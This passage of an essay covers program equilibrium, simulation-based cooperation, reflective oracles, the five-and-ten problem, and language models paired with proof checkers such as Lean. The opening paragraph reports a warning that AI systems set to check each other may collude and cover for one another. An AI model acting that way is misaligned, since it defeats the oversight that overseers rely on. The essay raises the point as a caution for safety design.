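All these programs read their opponent's entire code. Duclaux and colleagues also simulated populations of eight programs in which the more successful ones become more common. With full information, every population ended with everyone cooperating. With partial information, cooperation appeared abruptly. In one setting, when the programs' information removed 47% of the uncertainty about who the opponent was, every equilibrium was mutual defection, but at 48% every population reached full cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues see this partly as a warning, because two AI systems meant to check each other may also be in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where cooperating means covering for each other.

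### Cooperation by simulation

It may be impossible to prove anything useful about some opponents, such as large neural networks. A program can instead run its opponent and see what it does. But if two programs each run the other before moving, every run starts another and neither program ever moves.

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solves this problem with a program that has two rules:

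1. With a small probability ε, cooperate at once.
2. Otherwise, run the opponent's program against this one and make the same move.

Suppose two copies of this program play each other with ε = 0.1. The first cooperates at once with probability 0.1 and otherwise runs the second. The second also cooperates at once with probability 0.1 and otherwise runs the first again. This chain of runs has ten levels on average and goes beyond 50 levels about once in 200 games. It ends with probability 1, always with a program that cooperates. Every program further up the chain copies that move, so both players cooperate without proving anything.

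An opponent that cooperates with probability q meets cooperation with probability ε + (1 − ε)q. Its expected score is therefore

1 + 3(ε + (1 − ε)q) − q = 1 + 3ε + (2 − 3ε)q

As long as ε is below 2/3, the opponent's expected score rises with q, so it does best by always cooperating. With ε = 0.1, the opponent scores 3 if it always cooperates and 1.3 if it always defects. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, which also begins by cooperating and then copies the opponent. Against an opponent that always defects, the program averages 0.9 points, slightly less than the 1 point FairBot would get.

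*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that the program also cooperates with FairBot. The simulating program either cooperates at once or copies FairBot, so it cooperates if FairBot does. This is provable from the axioms and the code. So if there were a proof that the simulating program cooperates, FairBot would find it and cooperate, and the simulating program would too. By Löb's theorem, the proof exists. Only FairBot relies on logic here, although the simulating program may have to run FairBot's whole proof search to determine whether FairBot cooperates.

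With three players, if each program runs both of the others, each run starts 2(1 − ε) new ones on average. That is 1.8 when ε is 0.1, so the runs multiply and may never end. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) avoid this in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each program counts the numbers before the first one below ε. If the count is 3, it runs all the programs on the sequence with one, two and three numbers removed from the front, so their counts are 2, 1 and 0. A program with a count of 0 moves without running anything, so the process always ends.

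With a shared random sequence, the players can reach any possible combination of average scores that gives each player more than the others could limit them to. Cooper and colleagues prove that this fails in some games if the programs can only use separate random numbers.

The simulating program has no axioms or rules of inference, and it does not depend on whether any system of axioms is consistent. Simulation could still be called logic in a broader sense, because Duclaux and colleagues call a successful simulation a concrete computational proof of what the simulated program does. In that sense every computation is a proof, including the ones in AIXI's formula.

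### Reflective oracles

AIXI cannot simulate its copy because neither is a program. To predict each other, unrestricted agents need a device that can answer questions about agents that use the same device. A halting oracle can't do this, because questions about machines that consult it require a stronger oracle.

A reflective oracle answers questions about machines that consult the oracle itself. Each question is whether a machine T outputs 1 on input x with a probability greater than p. If T always halts, the oracle must answer "yes" when the probability is above p and "no" when it is below. When the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

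Leike and colleagues show why the random answers matter, using a machine that asks the oracle whether its own output is more likely to be 1 than 0. The machine then outputs 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no", so any definite answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers "yes" half the time, the machine outputs 1 with a probability of exactly 1/2, and the oracle is allowed to answer randomly in that case.

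If a machine may run forever, the oracle divides the missing probability between 0 and 1. Its probabilities therefore always sum to 1, unlike those of Solomonoff's prior. Reflective oracles are not computable, but Leike and colleagues proved that one is limit computable. They also proved that reflective oracles cannot serve as halting oracles, because the random answers leave out too much information.

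In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a program with this oracle can find out how likely its opponent is to cooperate without running it. If two programs simply match each other's probability, both may cooperate, but both may also defect, since any shared probability is consistent. A small chance of cooperating outright removes the ambiguity, as it does in simulation. The shared probability p must then satisfy

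p = ε + (1 − ε)p

and the only solution is p = 1.

The exact rule matters. *Prediction Based Robust Cooperation* discusses NicerBot, a program that cooperates with a probability ε higher than it expects from its opponent, and notes that NicerBot is not a best response to itself. With ε = 0.1, NicerBot always cooperates with an opponent that cooperates 90% of the time, so that opponent scores 3.1 instead of the 3 it would get by always cooperating. The same opponent would score only 2.83 against the program that cooperates outright 10% of the time and otherwise matches its opponent's probability.

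Reflective oracles also solve the grain-of-truth problem. Leike and colleagues used them to construct a set of strategies that includes every computable strategy and the best strategies of Bayesian agents who consider the whole set. Two such agents can each include the other's actual strategy among their hypotheses. They may still fail to learn to act well in an unknown world because, like AIXI, they explore too little. Thompson sampling leads to near-equilibrium play in every computable environment. An agent using this method picks a hypothesis at random according to its probability and acts on it for a while. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) uses reflective oracles to construct an agent that has consistent beliefs about its own future actions.

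The oracle also lets a predictor learn part of an opponent's behaviour. Suppose that in a repeated game the opponent's odd-round moves follow no computable rule, but each even-round move repeats the one before it. The standard Solomonoff prior can fail to learn this pattern. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, proves that a predictor based on the oracle does learn it. The proof compares the predictor with a hypothesis that predicts a repeat in even rounds and uses the predictor's own forecasts in odd ones. The predictor's set of hypotheses includes this one because the oracle allows hypotheses to consult the predictor. The predictor's total loss can therefore exceed the hypothesis's by only a limited amount, however long the game lasts.

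### Embedded universal prediction

Accurate prediction does not by itself lead to cooperation. If an agent is certain that its copy will cooperate, and takes this as fixed, it scores 4 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. Its copy reasons the same way, so both defect, and each correctly predicts that the other will.

The framework of Meulemans and colleagues changes how an agent relates its own move to the other player's. The agent's hypotheses describe whole universes, each of which generates the agent's actions as well as its observations and rewards. The agent predicts its own actions, and each action it then takes is evidence about which universe it is in.

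Suppose the agent thinks the other player will cooperate with probability 0.9 if the agent cooperates and 0.1 if it defects. Cooperating then has an expected score of 3 × 0.9 = 2.7, and defecting has an expected score of 1 + 3 × 0.1 = 1.3. In general, cooperating is better if it raises the probability that the other player cooperates by more than 1/3.

This applies evidential decision theory, which recommends the action one would be most pleased to learn one had taken. Causal decision theory, the more orthodox view, counts only the action's effects. The agent's move doesn't cause the other player's, so the other player cooperates with the same probability c whether the agent cooperates or defects. Cooperating is worth 3c and defecting 1 + 3c, so an agent that follows causal decision theory defects even against an exact copy. A supporter of this theory would say that the evidential agent mistakes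 evidence that the other player will cooperate for a way of making it cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues reply that an agent that is part of the world should take its similarity to other agents into account.

An agent can infer that it may be facing a copy of itself without being told. A universe that runs one 100-bit program twice takes little more than 100 bits to describe, while one that runs two unrelated 100-bit programs takes about 200. Under a prior that favours short descriptions, the other player is therefore far more likely to be a copy than any particular unrelated program of that length. Meulemans and colleagues prove that under such a prior, an agent's own behaviour always gives it some information about its environment.

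For the agent's predictions to converge, its hypotheses must include universes with other agents like it. Meulemans and colleagues achieve this with reflective oracles and with a new construction, the reflective universal inductor, a predictor that the programs among its own hypotheses can consult. They prove that such a predictor exists. Agents with a grain of truth eventually play nearly optimally by their own beliefs, including their beliefs about how similar they are to each other. These beliefs are guaranteed to match the real similarities only under further conditions, so two copies may not end up cooperating.

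### The five-and-ten problem

An agent that predicts its own actions may become certain that it will defect. It then cannot calculate how likely the other player is to cooperate if it cooperates too, because that would mean dividing by zero. For an agent that uses proofs, knowing its own action causes a worse difficulty, called the five-and-ten problem.

Suppose an agent can take either a $5 note or a $10 note. It searches for a proof of any sentence of the form "if I take the 5, I get x, and if I take the 10, I get y" in which x is greater than y. If it finds one, it takes the 5, and otherwise it takes the 10. This seems safe, because the 10 is obviously worth more. But in logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. Let S be the sentence

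"if I take the 5, I get 5, and if I take the 10, I get 0."

If S has a proof, the agent finds it and takes the 5. The first half of S is then true because the agent gets 5, and the second half because it does not take the 10. This reasoning can be carried out from the axioms, so they prove that if S is provable, S is true. By Löb's theorem, S is therefore provable, so the agent takes the 5. The proof is valid, but the design is flawed because the agent treats a true "if" sentence as information about what would have happened.

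Duclaux and colleagues found the same thing in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A program called DIMCID defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, the opponent defects". Critch and co-authors had stated in 2022 that it cooperates with a program that always cooperates. But any proof of that sentence makes DIMCID defect, and the sentence is then true because DIMCID doesn't cooperate. By the limited form of Löb's theorem, DIMCID finds such a proof and defects against every opponent if its limit is high enough. Against FairBot it scores 1, where a cooperator would score 3. A program that cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, the opponent cooperates" doesn't have this fault, because it responds to the proof by cooperating, so the sentence can be true only if the opponent cooperates too.

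One proposed repair prevents the agent from proving what it will do. The agent first looks for a proof that it will not take a certain action, and takes that action if it finds one. If the axioms prove only truths, no such proof exists. The argument for S now fails because a proof of S no longer guarantees that the agent takes the 5. To guarantee that, the axioms would have to rule out a proof that the agent will not take the 10, and they cannot prove that they are free of such errors.

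This rule is dangerous if the axioms are wrong, since a false proof that the agent will not drive off a cliff would make it drive off. The rule also assumes that the agent can search for proofs without limit. An agent with limited time can rule out only short proofs about its own actions, and longer ones may still mislead it.

Even with unlimited time, the rule fails in a case known as the troll bridge, where a troll blows up a bridge if the agent crosses it and the agent's axioms are inconsistent. The axioms are consistent, so the bridge is safe. But suppose the axioms prove that crossing leads to an explosion. The agent would then cross only if the axioms also proved that it would not cross. In that case the axioms would be inconsistent and the bridge would explode. So if the axioms prove that crossing leads to an explosion, it does. By Löb's theorem, the axioms therefore prove that crossing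 leads to an explosion, and the agent never crosses.

Another repair is to give every action a positive probability. Meulemans and colleagues require their agent's predictions to do this, and note that it is enough to include one universe in which the agent's actions are random. The agent can then always calculate an expected value for each action, but that value may be misleading. Suppose the agent is almost certain that it will defect, and would cooperate only in the random universe. Its cooperation there is no evidence that its copy will cooperate, so it expects little from cooperating and keeps defecting. Agents that occasionally try each action, such as the bounded inductive agents of Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, can correct such beliefs over many games but not in a single one.

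Causal decision theory avoids the problem by treating the action as if someone had set it from outside. The agent does not treat the action as evidence about the world, so it takes the 10. But it also ignores the connection between its action and its copy's, so it defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

### Which of these agents use logic

| Agent | Uses deduction to decide? | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
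| AIXI | No | The world is computable, so it contains no other AIXI |
| FairBot and PrudentBot with unlimited proofs | Yes | The players can read each other's code, and the axioms prove only truths |
| Thompson-sampling agents with a reflective oracle | No | All the agents can consult the same uncomputable oracle |
| Embedded universal predictor | No | An uncomputable predictor exists that its own hypotheses can consult, and the agent's action is evidence about others |

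Oesterheld's simulating program is not in the table because it does not need unlimited computation. It also uses no deduction, but it has to be able to run its opponent.

Hutter's statement that logic plays no role in the unrestricted model still holds for AIXI. But AIXI's guarantees do not cover a world that contains a copy of it, so AIXI is not a satisfactory model of the best unrestricted agent in such a world. An unrestricted agent can handle this case without deduction if it has a reflective oracle or something similar. As in the AIXI model, the agent then gets facts about programs that a real machine would have to work out for itself.

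If its axioms are true, FairBot's use of proof guarantees that it never scores 0. Prediction cannot guarantee this, and the embedded agent that expected 2.7 points from cooperating had a one-in-ten chance of scoring 0.

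## Language models that reason and use proof checkers

FairBot relies on proof and the embedded agent relies on prediction, but language models can use both. Developers first train them to predict text, and the strongest now write proofs that settle famous open problems. Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. A program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The text a model writes before its answer is called a chain of thought.

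*AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (Achille and Soatto, 2025) gives the example of a model looking for the largest zero of x³ + 5x² − 74x + 120. The model recalls a theorem that any rational zero must be a whole number that divides 120. It tries 1 and −1, which fail, and then 2, which works. It divides the polynomial by x − 2, factors the result into (x + 12)(x − 5), and answers 5.

This is deduction, and the theorem saves time by leaving only 32 candidates to try. But the model produced each line by predicting what was likely to follow the text so far, not by applying a rule of inference, and it could have written something false. Hutter thought that logical reasoning might emerge inside AIXI. In language models it has emerged from training, although the written steps don't always show how a model got its answer. For example, Achille and Soatto mention that a model may still answer correctly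 after writing only dots.

### What written steps add

Nearly all language models are transformers, which pass text through a fixed number of layers, each processing all the tokens in parallel. Without a chain of thought, they can therefore perform no more operations in sequence on a long question than on a short one.

Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, survey what this rules out. They compare transformers with fixed-depth circuits of "and", "or", "not" and "majority" gates, in which the number of gates grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. The problems these circuits can solve form the class TC⁰, which includes multiplying, dividing and sorting, as *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) notes, but probably not long deductions.

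Suppose a model has a list of rules such as "if A, then B" and "if B, then C", and has to say whether A leads to Z. This is the same problem as finding out whether one can drive from A to Z on a map of one-way streets. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, explain that a transformer that answers at once cannot solve it for maps of every size, unless two classes of problems that most researchers believe to be different are the same. The same holds for rules with several premises, such as "if A and B, then C". Written steps change this:

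| Steps written for an input of n tokens | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Of the order log n | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| Of the order n | Whatever a machine with a fixed number of states can, but nothing that takes much more than n² time |
| A fixed power of n | Exactly the problems an ordinary computer can solve in a time that is a fixed power of n |
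| No limit | Whatever any computer program can |

The proof shows how a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. The network itself lacks the memory to do this, so it uses the text it writes as memory. It writes one token for each step of the machine, recording the symbol written and the direction the machine moved. To find the symbol the machine is now reading, the transformer adds up the moves to get the current position, finds the last step at which the machine was there, and reads off what it wrote. For example, if the machine has moved right, right and left, it is one square to the right of where it started. It was last there on its second step, so the symbol from that step is still on the square.

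These theorems show that suitable networks exist, but not that training finds them, and Merrill and Sabharwal's construction uses an idealised form of the transformer. The limits also concern inputs of unbounded length, so a large network may handle short deductions in one pass. Kolaitis and Sengupta regard linking such results to trained models as a central open challenge. Still, the theorems give a bounded agent of this kind a reason to write out a long deduction instead of guessing its conclusion.

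### Learning measured in time saved

Achille and Soatto study tasks in which a checker can tell whether an answer is right. Levin search eventually solves every such task that has a solution, without any training. Learning can therefore make an agent faster on these tasks, but not more accurate in the long run.

They measure speed by dividing the length of a solution by the probability that the model will write it, and call the result proper time. If a model writes a certain 1,000-token solution with probability 1/500, the proper time is 500,000 tokens. Dividing by the probability prevents lucky guesses from counting as speed. A program that guesses half of a 20-bit password and searches for the rest has 2^10 candidates to try, but its guess is right only once in 2^10 attempts. Its proper time is 2^20, the same as for a program that tries every password.

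Training makes good solutions more probable. If it raises the probability of a solution from 2^−60 to 2^−20, the search becomes 2^40 times as fast, or about a trillion times. In general,

log₂(speed-up) = I(h : D)

where I(h : D) is the number of bits by which knowing the training data D shortens the description of the solution h. A useful hint in the prompt works the same way. Ten bits of relevant information, which may be only a few tokens, make the search about 1,000 times as fast.

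The possible speed-up depends on how complex the source of the tasks is. If solutions came from Solomonoff's prior, past solutions would almost never help with the next one, because the prior has a very short description and they could reveal little beyond that description. Human writing seems to contain an endless supply of facts, some common but most rare. Achille and Soatto assume that the information one stretch of n tokens gives about the next grows as n^β, with β about 0.8 for natural language. They derive that the training data should grow as L^(1/(1−β)), where L is the length of the longest solution needed. This gives L^5 for β = 0.8. Their numerical example uses an exponent of 1.25 instead, so its estimate of 100,000 training tokens for solutions of 10,000 tokens does not follow from their formula.

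An agent with unlimited computing power does not need to learn any of this, because it can try every answer. Achille and Soatto call such systems savants and warn that ever larger models could come to resemble them, scoring better on benchmarks with less insight. A theorem that shortens a search is useful to a bounded agent because it saves time, but it is useless to AIXI, the extreme case of a savant. This agrees with Hutter's remark about limited resources, at least for tasks with a reliable checker. Achille and Soatto do not discuss tasks in which the agent must also learn what counts as success.

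They also show that a model needs a search procedure around it. If an agent samples chains of thought one at a time and runs each to its end, the expected time can be infinite, because a few chains may be extremely long. The agent has to divide its time among several attempts, as Levin search does, or restart attempts that take too long.

### The model proposes, the checker decides

Mathematics has an unusually good checker in Lean. Leonardo de Moura developed the first version at Microsoft in 2013 to prove that computer code is correct. Proving a theorem in Lean means stating it and then applying tactics, small programs that each advance the proof by a step. To show that there is a prime above any number n, for example, one tactic defines p as the smallest prime factor of n! + 1, where n! is the product of the numbers from 1 to n. The remaining steps show that p is greater than n. If it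 weren't, p would divide both n! and n! + 1, and so would divide 1, which no prime does. At the end, a small part of Lean called the kernel checks the whole proof against the rules of the formal system, regardless of who or what suggested the tactics.

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that learned to choose tactics. A transformer with 3 billion parameters takes the current state of a proof as input, proposes tactics, and estimates how many more steps the proof needs. A tree search tries these tactics in Lean and concentrates on the promising branches. Each tactic subtracts one point. When a proof splits into parts, the value depends only on the longest part, so if one part needs three tactics and another needs seven, the value is −7. This rewards the system for splitting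 problems into parts of similar difficulty.

AlphaProof's network first learned from about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, and then from some 300,000 steps in proofs written by people. Further training required far more problems than people had written in Lean, so another language model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million formal statements. Many translations could be wrong without harming the training, because AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove a mistranslated problem. The network then learned from the attempts that Lean accepted.

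At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including one that only five contestants solved. Together with a separate system for geometry, it scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. For problems that asked for an answer as well as a proof, a language model suggested hundreds of answers, and AlphaProof quickly refuted most of the wrong ones. Each of the three proofs took two to three days.

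Newer systems went further within a couple of years. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that two of them wrote Lean proofs for all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition for undergraduates. Many systems now begin with ordinary language. *OpenProver* (2026) describes one that finds an informal proof, translates it into Lean, and uses Lean's error messages to repair the translation or, if necessary, the original proof.

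On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published separate proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from 1979. It concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. The formulas for larger tables have many more terms, over six billion for 13 rows, but there is a shortcut for the determinant. The proofs show that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, because the number of additions and multiplications it needs grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that an internal research version of Anthropic's model Claude found Anthropic's proof, which the company published with a version in Lean. The Lean version has passed three independently built checkers, according to Root.cz's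 *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026).

AIXItl would have had to search through every string of symbols for such a proof. The new systems also search, but they use a trained model's probabilities to choose where to look. A proof checker then applies the rules of logic to accept or reject each proof. If the checker works and its axioms are sound, an error by the model wastes time but can't make a false proof pass.

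### How long to think

Hubert and colleagues measured how much AlphaProof's results improve with more computing time per problem. The table gives the share of problems solved on three tests and the time on one TPU, Google's chip for neural networks. In the last two rows, AlphaProof also generated variants of each hard problem and trained on them before trying again.

| Average time per problem | School competitions | Mathematical Olympiads, without geometry | Putnam competition |
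|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 hours | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 days, with extra training | 97.5% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 days, with extra training | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The last row uses 360,000 times as much computation as the first. On the school problems, this raises the share solved by about three percentage points, so two minutes are nearly always enough. On the other two tests, it raises the number of problems solved by about three quarters or more. A system with a single fixed limit would waste time on easy problems or stop too early on hard ones. AlphaProof already adapts its limits to the problem during training.

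How an agent divides its time also matters. *Let Me Think!* (2025) argues, from the limits on transformers that answer immediately, that one long chain of thought can achieve as much as exponentially many short ones. To illustrate, suppose that chains too short to solve a problem are right only slightly more often than chance, and that this advantage halves with every step the problem requires. For a 20-step problem, the advantage is about one in a million. A majority vote would then need about a trillion short chains to be reliable, while one chain of 20 correct steps would be enough.

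When answers differ in quality instead of being simply right or wrong, the agent also has to decide when to stop. Achille and Soatto show that if it can forecast what further attempts would bring, this becomes what economists call Pandora's box problem. Each box costs c to open and contains an unknown prize X, and the agent may keep only the best prize it finds. The solution gives each box a threshold z such that

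average of max(X − z, 0) = c

The agent opens the box with the highest threshold first, and stops when its best prize is at least as large as every remaining threshold. Suppose two methods of attack each use computation worth 1. The first has a one-in-four chance of a result worth 10, and the second has a one-in-ten chance of a result worth 20. The first has the better average net return, 1.5 against 1, but its threshold is 6 and the second's is 10, so the agent should start with the second method. If that fails, the first is still available, and this order gives an average net return of 2.35 instead of 2.25. The rule puts a value on computation, as Russell and Wefald did, and a language model that followed it would need good forecasts of its own progress.

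Designers still set the overall limits on how much computation an agent can use. In *OEIS Open* (2026), agents try to prove or disprove conjectures about sequences of whole numbers. They can check how much time and how many tokens they have left, and usually continue until they settle the conjecture or have spent a fixed sum, $50 on the full set of conjectures and $200 on a smaller one. Achille and Soatto argue that training can't fix the right balance between time and accuracy in advance, because that balance depends on the task and on what the user is willing to pay.

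### Do a model's probabilities respect logic?

The probabilities that a language model gives to the next token always add up to 1, because the final step of the calculation divides each token's value by the total for all tokens. This makes its predictions about text coherent, but the probabilities it gives to answers to different questions can still be incoherent. For example, a model might give "yes" a probability of 0.6 after "Is 8,633 prime?" and 0.7 after "Does 8,633 have a factor other than 1 and itself?". These two probabilities should add up to 1, not 1.3, because exactly one of the questions has the answer "yes".

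A tester can find such errors without knowing the right answer by asking logically related questions. A similar test uses Bayes' rule to check whether new evidence changes a model's probabilities as much as its earlier answers imply. Georg Gottlob said in a 2024 talk that one failure of language models is that they don't detect and resolve contradictions across a series of their own answers. *Integrating Reasoning Systems for Trustworthy AI* (Nerode and Liu, 2024) summarises the talk.

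A chain of thought can remove some of these contradictions. Once the model has written 8,633 = 89 × 97, the correct answers to both questions are easy to predict. Its probabilities have changed through thinking alone, as I. J. Good said they should for a limited reasoner. But the calculation helps only while it is in the text the model is reading, so in another conversation the model may again call the number prime.

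Some errors or gaps are unavoidable. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, consider a system that judges whether programs always halt, may answer "don't know", and is never wrong. They construct a program that runs the system on the program's own code. If the system answers "halts", the program runs forever, and otherwise it stops at once. Since the system is never wrong, it can't answer "halts", so the program halts. People who trust the system can follow this argument and know the answer, but the system can never give it. The paper claims a similar limit for calibrated systems that give probabilities, meaning that about 70% of the programs they rate at 0.7 do halt.

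The result is less damaging to AI than the paper's title suggests. A second AI system that assumed the first was accurate could also give the answer, and people face the same difficulty with questions about their own reasoning. The definition of accuracy is also very strict, since a single wrong answer violates it. Panigrahy and Sharan do not claim that people can do something no machine can.

### Three ways to build a reasoner

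One option is to let the model reason in ordinary language from what it has learned. This works for questions that nobody has stated formally, which include most practical decisions. Formal proof is also laborious. *OpenProver* reports that translating a proof into Lean is often harder than finding it, and a reader of Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports formal proofs about Turing machines about 1,000 times as long as the human versions. Many questions have no suitable axioms, which is why the Darwin Gödel Machine tests its changes instead of proving them.

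The case against relying on learned reasoning alone is that errors accumulate. If each step has a 99% chance of being right and nobody corrects mistakes, a chain of 100 steps has only a 37% chance of being entirely right. Models do notice and correct many of their errors, but very long arguments need a very low error rate. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic found with Claude in November 2026 has about 17 million lines, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. At one error per million lines, it would contain about 17 errors. No person could have read it all, but the proof checker Lean accepted it.

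A second design gives the model formal tools. Henry Kautz argued in 2024, in Nerode and Liu's volume, that a language model with access to theorem provers and planners already combines intuitive and deliberate reasoning at a basic level. Kautz gave GPT-4 a puzzle about three houses in a row, owned by Alice, Bob and Charles, whose pets are a bird, a cat and a dog. Alice has the cat, the dog is not next to the cat, and Charles lives to the right of Alice. GPT-4 reasoned step by step and got it wrong. Kautz's remedy was to have the model translate the puzzle into logical formulas and pass them to a program that finds every way to satisfy them. Current models solve much harder puzzles unaided, but the same division of labour later worked with Lean.

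A third design represents uncertainty explicitly. In the same volume, Luc De Raedt proposes starting with a logic, adding probabilities, and letting neural networks supply some of the facts. Suppose a network reads two handwritten digits and assigns a probability of 0.9 to the first being a 3 and 0.8 to the second being a 5. If the two readings are independent and no other pair of readings adds up to 8, the rules of arithmetic give a probability of 0.72 that the sum is 8. Yoshua Bengio's proposal for a "Scientist AI" applies a related idea on a larger scale. One part of the system would generate theories that might explain the data, and another would answer questions by averaging over the theories, weighted by their probability. The system would have no goals of its own, and Bengio hopes it could estimate whether an action proposed by another AI system is dangerous.

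This design is meant to provide a probability that takes rival explanations into account, which neither fluent argument nor formal proof does. A system that considers several theories can detect that one of them predicts disaster, whereas a model that has found one convincing theory may act on it. The difficulty is computation, because exact inference is hard even in modest Bayesian networks. Neural networks would therefore have to approximate the averages, and no checker that needs as little computation as Lean's kernel can confirm that an approximation is good. A probabilistic system can combine all three designs by using proofs for its mathematics and a language model to suggest theories.

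### What a checked proof leaves open

The three-house puzzle shows a weakness in handing problems to formal tools. The clues put Alice and the cat on the left, the bird in the middle and the dog on the right. If "to the right of" means anywhere to the right, Charles could live in either of the other two houses, so the puzzle has two solutions. If it means immediately to the right, Charles has the bird. A solver will answer correctly under either reading, but it can't determine which one the puzzle's author meant.

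Mathematics has the same problem. Suppose that someone translating "8,633 is prime" into Lean defines a prime as a number with no divisor from 2 to 88. Lean will accept a valid proof that 8,633 is prime, even though it equals 89 × 97. NDTV reports that Anthropic makes the same distinction in the notes on its VP ≠ VNP proof, where it explains that Lean confirms the statements in the formal files but not that they match the paper's claims. Another reader of Computational Complexity warns that someone who doesn't know Lean can't tell what an AI system has formalised for them.

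Some systems therefore add a second kind of check. In *AIProver* (2026), Lean checks that the proof is valid and has no gaps, and a separate judge checks the remaining conditions. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes an agent whose only task is to compare the Lean code with the original statement. That system can also adopt a published result as an axiom, and the same agent checks that the axiom matches the publication. These comparisons are judgements about meaning, so they are less certain than Lean's check of the proof.

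The gap is wider when the statement is about the world. Lean could prove that a mail-sorting program always sends a letter to the bin for the postcode it has read, but not that the program read the handwriting correctly or that the person who ordered it wanted letters sorted by postcode. Wei Dai argued in 2002 that whatever judges an agent's success must be as intelligent as the agent. Lean's kernel is an exception because it reliably checks proofs it could never have found, but someone must first decide what to prove.
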